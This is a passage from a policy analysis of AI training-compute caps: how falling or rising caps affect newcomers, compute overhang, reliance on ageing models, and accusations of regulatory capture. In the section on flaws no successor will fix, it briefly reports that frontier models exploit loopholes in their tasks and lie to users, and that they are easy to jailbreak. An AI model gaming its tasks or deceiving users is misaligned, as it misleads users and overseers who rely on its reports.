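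Companies would lose intellectual property that accounts for much of their value, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but expects governments to settle for something weaker, based on outside auditors. Firms would also have less reason to pay for experiments that competitors could copy immediately. The AI Futures Project welcomes that because it wants algorithms to improve more slowly. But its domestic proposal would require publication only of safety research, partly because China would not be publishing in return.

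Publication could also spread dangerous knowledge. In an online discussion of AI 2040, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that inspecting data centres could not contain it. He wanted penalties for sharing such results. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them. Like the critic's proposal, MIRI's draft agreement would restrict publication, allowing researchers to share only work on permitted methods.

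A contributor to the scenario preferred a variant that would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms keep improving. He thought this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. Under this variant, newcomers could keep looking for more efficient methods. But if the restrictions mainly limited new chips, firms that already had a million chips would keep them, and a firm with ten thousand would find it very hard to buy more.

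## Fixed, falling and rising caps and who can reach the frontier

The catch-up times so far assume a fixed cap, but in practice the cap would probably change. MIRI's draft and Aguirre's plan both let governments adjust it, and supporters of a cap disagree about whether it should later fall or rise. A falling cap would offset some or all of what newcomers gain from better algorithms.

### A cap that moves

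Let the cap change by a factor c each year, so that c is 1 for a fixed cap, 1/2 for one that halves annually and 2 for one that doubles. Algorithms improve by a factor g, as before. Effective compute at the cap then grows by c × g a year, and a newcomer matches a model trained with R times the original cap after

T = ln R / ln(c × g) years.

For R = 500 and g = 3, a newcomer's wait under a fixed cap is 5.7 years, as already calculated. The wait is about 3.5 years if the cap doubles every year and about 15 years if it halves every year. If the cap falls to a third of its level each year, the fall exactly offsets g and no newcomer ever catches up.

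To get that last result, a regulator has to know g, but estimates of it vary widely. If the regulator cuts the cap to a third each year and algorithms double in efficiency each year, the 500-fold gap grows to about 3,800-fold after five years. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, the policy fails, because newcomers match the old model in just over five years.

The two factors may also move together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI systems can complete. In the model, this length grows with training compute and better algorithms, and in the long run developers' compute for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve. The data cover 2019 to 2025, so the relationship might not hold under a cap. A law that limits only single runs needn't slow experiments much, but one that also shrinks the supply of chips probably would.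 If g fell from 3 to 1.7 as a result, even a cap that only halved each year would keep newcomers behind permanently.

### Why some people want the cap to fall

The usual argument for a falling cap is that a fixed one permits stronger models every year. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall over time "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted to shut down all large GPU clusters, which would leave the owners of existing models with little hardware to serve customers.

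Barnett argues more narrowly that governments must lower the threshold if developers become able to train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. That could happen soon, later or never, so his argument doesn't by itself imply yearly cuts.

How soon the cap must fall depends on its purpose. MIRI mentions people who might want nobody ever to train a better model than those that predate the agreement, for instance because they fear job losses. Even they could leave a cap of 10^24 FLOP unchanged for 5.7 years if g = 3, then cut it to a third of its level each year. Newcomers would then match the old models, and no new model would surpass them. Cutting the cap from the first day would keep all new models far below those already in use. The best reason to do so is uncertainty about g. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the cuts would have to start after a year and a half instead of 5.7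 years.

A falling cap favors developers that train earlier, even among new entrants. Suppose a research ban holds g at 1 and the cap halves each year. A start-up that trains in the first year may use 10^24 FLOP, but one that arrives five years later may use only about 3 × 10^22. The later firm can't match the earlier one, let alone the owner of Grok 4.

Enforcement also gets harder as the limit drops. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s, the most its draft leaves unmonitored, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the limit fell by two-thirds each year from that level, the same chips could reach it in 81 days after two years and in nine days after four. By then the limit would be close to 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI chose as its monitoring threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

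### What would make a cap rise

The simplest rising cap follows a published schedule. It helps newcomers even when research can't. If a ban held g at 1, a cap that doubled every year would still let them catch up in nine years.

A calendar could instead limit how quickly AI improves. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher lists a speed limit on annual capability gains as one form a moratorium could take. Such a rule sets c × g in the formula directly. If it let effective compute double each year, newcomers would match Grok 4 after nine years regardless of the pace of research, because the regulator would tighten the compute cap whenever algorithms improved faster. The regulator would again have to measure g. In AI 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, nations hold growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits, which limit total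 compute rather than the size of single training runs.

How fast developers may advance could also depend on evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project considers a maximum risk threshold the best regime if governments can run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, which might have to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. The drawback for a newcomer is that nobody can predict when it will be allowed to advance.

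*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies that uncertainty. Its model sets a monthly limit on risk and lets development slow until safety research has made the next step acceptable. If safety research is as productive as the baseline assumes, the limit delays development by about a year. The delay grows to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under rules that instead fix how companies divide their compute, development dates stay the same in all these cases, but the risk depends on how well safety research goes. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

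Assessing companies one by one could favour incumbents, who already have safety staff and evaluation records. The AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk judgements to punish a particular company, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies to everyone. Raising one common cap when the evidence improves would avoid some of these problems, but a careful newcomer would have to wait for rivals that are careless before it could use more compute.

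Ord prefers a collective decision. He distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which stays until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks it would be very hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it. If raising a cap required that kind of consent, the cap might stay fixed for decades, and newcomers would then depend entirely on better algorithms.

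### The price of keeping up

A rising cap lets newcomers pass the old models sooner, but each increase makes a training run at the limit more expensive. If MIRI's limit doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 10^27 FLOP, and at constant prices the cost of a run at the limit would rise from about $1 million to about $1 billion.

Chips get cheaper, though. If performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects, the run in year ten would cost about $74 million. That figure fits a law that caps training but doesn't restrict chip development. MIRI's draft restricts the development of better chips, so the billion-dollar figure fits it better.

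At either price, a newcomer could still overtake Grok 4. A training run at the cap would do this after three and a half years, when the cap would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the run would cost $11 million even at constant prices. After about seven years, however, the cap would exceed what 10,000 H100s can do in a year, and the smaller firm from the earlier comparison would need more or better chips to stay at the frontier.

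A slower rise avoids most of this. If the cap grew 1.3-fold a year, as fast as hardware price-performance improves, a run at the limit would always cost about $1 million. Newcomers would match Grok 4 in 4.6 years, only 13 months later than if the cap doubled every year.

Doubling a high cap adds far more to the cost of a run than doubling a low one. A run at Aguirre's limit already costs about $1 billion. Three doublings would raise that to $8 billion at constant prices, or $3.6 billion with better hardware. The largest firms could probably pay that, but few others could. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expected companies the size of today's big technology firms to be able to fund far larger runs without government help or breakthroughs in chipmaking. If a cap is going to rise, newcomers therefore do best when it starts low and rises slowly.

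### The rush before the start date

Developers normally avoid very long training runs because better chips and methods arrive, and a rival may release a newer model, before the run ends. A cap with a known start date weakens both reasons. A model finished the day before the cap starts may have no stronger competitor for years.

If governments announced MIRI's cap a year ahead, a developer could spend the whole year on one run in a data centre like the one at New Carlisle, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would reach almost 9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 17 times Grok 4's total. R would rise from 500 to about 8,700, and the catch-up time at g = 3 would rise from 5.7 years to 8.3. The developer could not use those chips for customers or experiments during the run, and a first attempt at that scale might go badly. Firms with several such sites could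 take that risk, an option that newcomers without any would not have.

Barnett expects that states anticipating a global ban might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity once the ban begins.

A cap's schedule also affects these incentives after the start date. When c × g is below 1, the largest permitted run gets weaker each year, so every year each firm has an incentive to train as large a model as it can immediately. When c × g is above 1, a firm can train a stronger model by waiting. Under a cap that doubles annually with g = 3, a newcomer that delays its run by a year can use six times as much effective compute.

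A retroactive cutoff that exempts only models trained before the talks began would remove much of the reward for rushing, because developers would have to withdraw models trained in the final rush when the law took effect. Finance ministers do something similar when they apply a tax change from the day they announce it.

The owner could still profit from such a model until the cap began, and could use it to write training data for a smaller successor. The owner might also claim that a new model was only an updated version of an exempt one. To help inspectors test such claims, developers could register a digital fingerprint of each finished model's weights with a regulator. Inspectors could then check whether those exact weights had existed on the cut-off date. But registration would have to begin before that date, and the industry would infer from a sudden demand for fingerprints that a cap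 was coming.

An earlier cut-off date also preserves an earlier ranking of developers. If a 10^24 cap had exempted only models released by January 2025, OpenAI could have kept GPT-4, but xAI would have lost Grok-3, which came out a month later. A retroactive date stops leaders from extending their lead at the last minute, but it also takes away the model of any newcomer that caught up after that date. A recent and unexpected cut-off would be best for competition, but governments that negotiate in public for two years can't easily set one.

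### What happens when a cap ends

A firm with a million H100s and one with ten thousand can both train models up to a low compute cap. If the cap ends, even after years, the larger firm can complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, while the smaller one can reach only 10^25 FLOP in that time. The smaller firm would need about four years to make up this 100-fold difference through better algorithms at g = 3.

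Researchers discuss this possibility as compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term for how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems, mainly through more training compute, if they wanted to and the law allowed it. The post compares two simplified scenarios. In one, laboratories catch up to where they would have been without the cap. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and laboratories never make up the lost time. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two and doubts that history offers a good comparison.

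The catch-up would probably be only partial. A developer learns how to do a run of 10^28 FLOP partly by doing one of 10^27 first. AI products also bring in revenue, data and staff that speed up later work, and a cap would have reduced all of these. A developer with a large fleet might then need several rounds of training to use it at full scale. This would give followers some warning, but it would not give them more chips.

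The overhang matters only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it. According to AI Impacts, the law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival's breakthrough. AI Impacts therefore recommends planning for what follows the cap, perhaps a ceiling that rises gradually. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP rose tenfold a year instead of ending all at once, the firm with ten thousand H100s could keep up with it for two years before falling behind.

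AI Impacts also counts it as a drawback that a cap uses up the leaders' head start and leaves more laboratories level with one another. Anyone worried about entrenchment would see that as a benefit, but the more firms can compete at the limit, the more of them can race once the cap ends.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Software progress stops under the agreement, but total compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day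 if it collapsed in 2040. Forethought adds that by then more companies and countries would have enough chips and software to start one.

AI 2040 proposes to deter this by putting each side's data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that leaders would carry out the threat, since it would wreck much of their own economies. It leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later far more easily than they could remove them. Ord sees the same danger, with many actors just below the threshold and ready to race. But he thinks a long moratorium might also become normal and discourage speculative investment, and that governments could extend it to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment.

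Chip growth may also end a pause sooner. In Gan's model of two rival countries, a follower needs 12 months to reach a halted leader's level when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months two years later, because its compute has kept growing. A follower with as much compute as the leader from the start would need 4.4 months. Catching up faster helps the follower but leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. In the main example, an agreement can hold voluntarily for only about 19 months, though cheaper monitoring or joint safety research would extend that.

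A fast restart after a pause is not always more dangerous. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. After a pause, a developer with more chips moves through the later, riskier levels faster and spends less time at each. In the paper's scenario, a year's pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points from 75 percent, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. A pause that starts after about month 13 of an 18-month development period raises the risk instead. The early-pause result also assumes that taking a step quickly makes it no more dangerous per unit of progress, which people worried about overhang dispute. Gan notes that even Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which argues that high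 risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today, lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

Laboratories with spare chips also don't have to hurry. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples each year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original timetable with an eighth of its chips instead of half. A regulator could hold every laboratory to that pace and let them use the remaining chips for customers or safety research. This would require a law that outlasted the original cap, and it would in effect be a rising cap.

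### The schedules compared

The table starts each schedule at 10^24 FLOP and compares it with a model the size of Grok 4, with g = 3 and hardware that improves 1.3-fold a year. The last column shows the effective compute of a training run at the cap after ten years, as a multiple of Grok 4's, which measures part of the loss in safety. The year-ten figures are only rough guides, because g is unlikely to stay constant for that long.

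| Cap each year | Old model stays ahead for | Price of an at-cap run in year ten | Who can reach the frontier | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third | Indefinitely | About $1 | Nobody new, though anyone can afford the cap | 1/500 of Grok 4, but inspectors would have to watch home computers |
| Halves | 15 years | About $70 | Nobody new until then | About a ninth of Grok 4, with small clusters to police |
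| Stays fixed | 5.7 years | $73,000 | Almost any firm from year six | About 120 times Grok 4 |
| Rises 1.3-fold | 4.6 years | $1 million | Most funded start-ups from year five | About 1,600 times Grok 4 |
| Doubles | 3.5 years | $74 million | Start-ups from year four, mainly richer firms by year ten | About 120,000 times Grok 4 |
| Stays fixed for ten years, then ends | 5.7 years | No upper limit once the cap ends | Almost any firm from year six, then the owners of the largest fleets | About 120 times Grok 4, then possibly a 1,000-fold jump in run size within a month |

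## Long dependence on a fixed set of old models

If a research ban stops algorithms from improving, or a compute cap falls as fast as they improve, no new model will match those trained before the limit. The set of strongest legal models can then shrink but not grow. The hardwired pause would last perhaps ten years, and MIRI's halt could last decades. If such a rule began in 2027, a hospital that wanted the best available AI in 2037 would have to choose among models at least ten years old.

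### Keeping an old model up to date

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date of the newest text in its training data. The model has no information about later events, laws or software unless someone supplies it.

Retrieval is the cheapest way to update an old model's answers. Before the model answers, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Neither plan restricts this, because it involves no training. It should work well for a fact that fits on a page, such as a new tax rate, and less well when a whole field has changed and the model can no longer identify what to search for. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dai and colleagues that tested models on questions from daily news. Accuracy fell between 2020 and 2024, with a faster decline after each model's cut-off, and retrieval did not stop the decline.

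Owners can also train an old model on newer text. At six FLOP per parameter per token, MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 170 billion tokens, or one with a trillion on about 17 billion. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) filtered 114 monthly releases of a large English web archive and found 100 billion to 500 billion usable tokens in each. A single run could therefore train the trillion-parameter model on at most a sixth of one month's text.

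An old model may not need much more training text to update its knowledge. Öncel and colleagues took six open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on educational web pages dating from after each model's cut-off. Five of the six then did better on questions about recent news. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.09. A selected set of 6 billion tokens worked almost as well as a broader set of 40 billion, and in the two models the researchers checked, progress levelled off within the first third of training. But these results may not carry over to a model a hundred times larger. Models pretrained on more text per parameter also tended to learn less, with one exception among the six.

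Updating a model also makes it lose some of what it knew. On true-or-false questions about recent events, the model that gained most went from wrong to right on 25 percent and from right to wrong on 13 percent. Some of those changes must have been guesses that happened to change, since guessing at random would get half the questions right. Over 191 measurements, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. Their average score on 13 tests of general ability barely changed. A hospital that has spent years checking a model's answers might still prefer a known gap in the model's knowledge to new mistakes it has to find.

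To test whether a model still works well after many updates in a row, Li and colleagues updated a 3-billion-parameter model 113 times with web text from 2013 to 2024. When they trained it on new text alone, it lost much of the older material. When half of each batch came from earlier months, it roughly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, using less than 40 percent of the compute. However, the old text made it worse on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch.

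Half of a 17-billion-token allowance would then be old text. The small model was also trained on about one token per parameter in each update. A trillion-parameter model would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP per update to match that ratio, which is 60 times MIRI's limit, although a large model may need less.

Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the base model before fine-tuning it, so an owner would also have to repeat the post-training after each update. If the original reinforcement learning took 10^25 FLOP, MIRI's limit rules out repeating it. The owner could instead train the finished model on new text, but this might damage the behaviour it learned in post-training. Under the hardwired pause, this option would also disappear as inference-only chips replaced chips that can train models.

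The old models' knowledge becomes outdated, which gives newcomers one of their few openings under a research ban. A start-up could use 10^24 FLOP every year to train a new model on current law or software from the beginning. Customers might use the new model for recent knowledge and keep an old one for difficult reasoning.

### Shared mistakes

Users of a closed list could protect themselves by checking one model against another, but only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, against a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong,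 against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, and a closed list would consist of the most accurate models of its day.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 events that had already happened or failed to happen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If all errors are equally large on average, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

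n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and adding more such models could never raise that above 1.3. Three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

This probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. Similarly, Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models that succeed on easy test questions and fail on hard ones agree more than a simple calculation predicts, even when nothing else connects them. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but models may still choose the same wrong answer because it is the most plausible one. Whatever the cause, a second model that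 repeats the first one's mistake doesn't help a user who wants a second opinion.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that it can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each member would otherwise use. In hiring, for instance, a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates is rejected by every employer that uses it, whereas employers judging separately would make different mistakes.

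Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. The 20 percent presumably includes some unsuitable applicants who were fairly rejected.

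In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and applicants had preferences among firms. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the few favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Firms did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity.

A cap can make each mistake last longer. Without one, an applicant whom today's models underrate may do better with next year's, but a closed list of models could reject the same person for a decade. The cap doesn't create the similarity between models, and it might even keep them from growing more alike by stopping them from becoming more accurate.

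### Flaws that no successor will fix

Scher and colleagues point out that frontier models remain easy to jailbreak, which means users can get around the developer's restrictions with the right prompts. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. Developers now make many of their corrections in the next model, but under a long cap they would have to repair the old one instead.

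Small repairs should fit within the limits, since 10^23 FLOP is plenty to fine-tune a model to refuse a newly discovered attack or to train a separate filter that screens prompts and answers. Behaviour with no known cause is harder to fix. Researchers can't yet trace most of a model's choices to particular parameters, so an owner may suppress the cases it has found without removing the tendency behind them. If researchers discovered a better way to remove such tendencies, the agreement's technical body would have to add it to the approved list before anyone could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP.

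Attackers would also have ten years to study the same models. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, and attackers can search for jailbreaks in private if the model's weights are open. Some supporters of the hardwired pause suggest chips with a model's weights built into their circuits. These would make the problem worse, because an owner could add filters around such a chip but could repair the model only by replacing the hardware.

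### When the owner changes its mind

Developers now sell each model for only a short time. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned users of its automation software that anything they had built on Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would stop working after that date.

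OpenAI gave about three months' notice that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. It gave six months' notice for one of its image models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 10 December 2026, 16 months after its release. The customer relied on the smaller GPT-5-mini and could not tell whether OpenAI was shutting down the whole GPT-5 family or only one dated version.

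Customers can tolerate a model's retirement because a newer one is usually available. On a closed list, the replacement would be another old model, quite possibly a competitor's. Owners would have less reason to retire their best models, since there would be no better model to run on the same chips. But keeping a model available still costs money. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives this as one of the reasons for retirement. An owner might well drop its weaker models on the list and keep the most profitable one.

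Prices would be harder to keep down. A developer that overcharges today can lose its customers to a better model within weeks. With a fixed set of models, it would compete only with other old ones, and customers that had spent years fitting their software to one model couldn't switch cheaply. Open-weight models would limit what owners could charge if any of them were good enough.

The number of owners would also tend to fall. Suppose six firms own all the models on the list and one goes bankrupt. Its creditors will sell the weights to the highest bidder, which could easily be one of the other five. In most industries a start-up might eventually replace the failed firm, but here the law would prevent it from training a comparable model. Competition authorities could block the sale, but they would then need another buyer with enough chips to run the model. If the chips also moved, MIRI's draft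 would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

### The case for keeping the same tools

Long use also has advantages. Airlines fly aircraft designed decades ago, and long experience with those designs has contributed a good deal to their safety record. Investigators study each accident, and regulators can order every operator of the same type to replace a faulty part. A fixed set of models would allow faults to be found and fixed in a similar way. Researchers could repeat one another's experiments years later, and Anthropic concedes that retiring models limits research. Businesses would not have to test a replacement every year or two.

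Shared mistakes would also become easier to manage. Kim and colleagues want the organisations that rank models to keep measuring which ones make the same mistakes. These measurements now go out of date with the next release, but on a closed list they would stay useful until someone updated a model. A bank could then use them to choose the two models least likely to miss the same fraud.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can usually find out why a part failed and replace it without changing the rest of the aircraft, but retraining a model to correct one answer may spoil another, as the news experiments showed. Models also face opponents who may spend years looking for ways to make them fail, which aircraft normally don't. Experience would help most with narrow, repeated jobs such as reading invoices, where users could check the results and keep a record of errors, and much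 less with an assistant that strangers can ask anything.

### Escrow and maintenance duties

Software customers sometimes protect themselves through escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. A law could require the same for model weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and, according to endoflife.date, may make some available again. But a backup held by the developer doesn't protect customers if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to sell.

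An escrow agent would have to hold the model's weights, the software that runs it, the filters around it and any later updates, and regularly test that the whole system starts. Somebody would also need enough chips to serve the customers. Each extra copy is another target for thieves, so a government worried about misuse would probably keep the copies in a few inspected facilities. Escrow works fairly well when an owner fails or abandons a model. It doesn't prevent high prices unless the law also requires the weights to be released when an owner charges too much, which would amount to compulsory access.

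Maintenance duties would apply while the owner was in business. The law could require owners to repair serious security flaws, offer a yearly update and give perhaps two years' notice of withdrawal. Owners should also have to run the same tests before and after each update and publish the results. Öncel and colleagues found that an owner can put new knowledge into a small add-on without changing the original weights. In their tests, a large enough add-on worked about as well as retraining the whole model. Customers who preferred the earlier version could keep it, and the owner could quickly reverse a bad update.

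These duties cost money, and the smallest owners would find them hardest to afford and might sell to larger ones. A levy on all owners could pay to maintain models whose owners had failed. Owners should be able to afford the levy under a low cap, since they would have no new frontier models to pay for.

### Permits to train a replacement

Governments could also let someone train a new above-cap model when an old one needs replacing, provided the new model is no more capable. The Washington Naval Treaty let navies replace ageing capital ships and required them to notify one another when they did. But the treaty limited a ship's size, and a modern ship could be more capable than an old one of the same tonnage.

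A replacement permit based on FLOP would have the same weakness. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a run using Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have 243 times Grok 4's effective compute after five years. A regulator could offset this by reducing the allowance to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would have to know the rate of algorithmic progress. After 5.7 years at that rate, a model equal to Grok 4 could be trained under MIRI's cap and would need no permit.

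Replacement permits therefore matter most under a research ban, but the ban also makes them easier to control. MIRI suggests that predictions of a model's abilities might become reliable if algorithms and data stopped improving. A permit could then restrict the new training run to the FLOP and methods used for the old model. The technical body could test the new model at intervals and stop the run if the model became too capable. MIRI's draft already gives it these powers over smaller runs. The draft also lets it authorise runs above the cap for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Allowing a general-purpose replacement would require a very broad reading of that exception.

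Even a strictly equal replacement would weaken the cap. Training a replacement for Grok 4 with old methods would take 100,000 H100s about five months at 40 percent of peak speed. MIRI's draft would let the technical body slow the connections between chips so that a data centre could run models but not train large ones. Each permit to train a replacement would require an exception for a large cluster and for a team that still knew how to use it. A government that broke the agreement could start with that cluster and team. The replacement would also be stronger than MIRI wants any new model to be.

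So permits based only on FLOP would defeat the cap's purpose wherever research continued. Permits for the same FLOP and methods would not necessarily raise the frontier, but they would make cheating faster and inspection harder. They seem worth that risk only if an essential model had a fault that nobody could repair and no other model could do its work. Retraining might not remove the fault if it came from the old data or methods. The replacement would probably still make some different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

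The effect on newcomers depends on who may use the permit to train a retiring model's replacement. If only the retiring model's owner may use it, that owner keeps its place on the list permanently. If the government can offer the place to another firm, a newcomer could use it to own a model as strong as the old ones, and may have no other way to do so.

If the main problem is that the old models are ageing, allowing more compute for updates would be safer than allowing a replacement. The technical body could allow 10^24 FLOP per update if the owner used approved methods and trained only on newly published text. A trillion-parameter model could then learn from 170 billion tokens, using one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But this would also help the old models' owners compete with start-ups whose main selling point was more recent knowledge.

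## Whether incumbents gain from a cap, and the charge of regulatory capture

A low cap that keeps old models valuable for decades gives their owners an obvious financial reason to support it. Critics often accuse AI companies that want to slow down of acting on financial motives. The accusation combines three claims: that incumbents want limits for profit, that they would profit, and that limits harm competition.

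Incumbents might lobby for a cap, profit from it, or face less competition under it, and each can be true without the others. An incumbent might lobby for a cap to protect its best model, then lose market value because investors had been counting on models it could no longer train. Another might oppose MIRI's draft and profit from it anyway, while competition stayed about as weak as it would have been under continued scaling. A cap could also shut out newcomers and still leave every incumbent poorer, if they lost more on idle chips than they gained from weaker rivals.

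In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) defends a petition he signed in July 2026 by saying that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He may well be right, but their sincerity would rebut only the claim about motives.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it mainly serves them. A few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they spend heavily to get it, while each customer loses too little to fight back. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

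A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. An audit costing $20 million a year would take about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's annual sales, based on the first half of 2026, but 40 percent of the sales of a start-up earning $50 million. A FLOP cap, by contrast, mainly hurts well-funded challengers, such as xAI in 2024.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, called his version "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and describes him as both preacher and bootlegger. Yandle's account doesn't require hypocrisy, however, because the bootleggers can profit even when the Baptists are sincere.

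### The 2026 dispute

None of the texts that started the 2026 dispute calls for a fixed FLOP cap. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* collects the responses. Francesco Bianchi, a professor at Johns Hopkins, thought it convenient for a market leader to ask to freeze the status quo. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics suspected that frontier companies wanted to frighten governments into banning open weights, which threaten the companies' profits, and allowing only "trusted developers". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic did not want a pause and called the suggestion "perfectly timed for the IPO", the company's upcoming sale of shares.

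Bianchi and Marcus describe different ways of profiting. A freeze protects a leader's position only if it happens, but talk of one might impress investors even if nobody acts on it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was calling for systems that would make a pause possible, not for a pause itself.

The petition O'Callahan signed, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, called it outrageous for the two leading laboratories to seek global constraints on the whole sector. He also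 argued that such constraints would not bind China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's language. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he describes pacing as "in everyone's interest".

Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global arrangement. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He came closest to a cap by including training compute among the things companies might agree to limit, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, but he proposed no figure.

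He also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics could fairly read this as a promise to keep the current leaders ahead. A slowdown on these terms may equally be the only kind those leaders would accept voluntarily.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar charge about countries, claiming that the plan would hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

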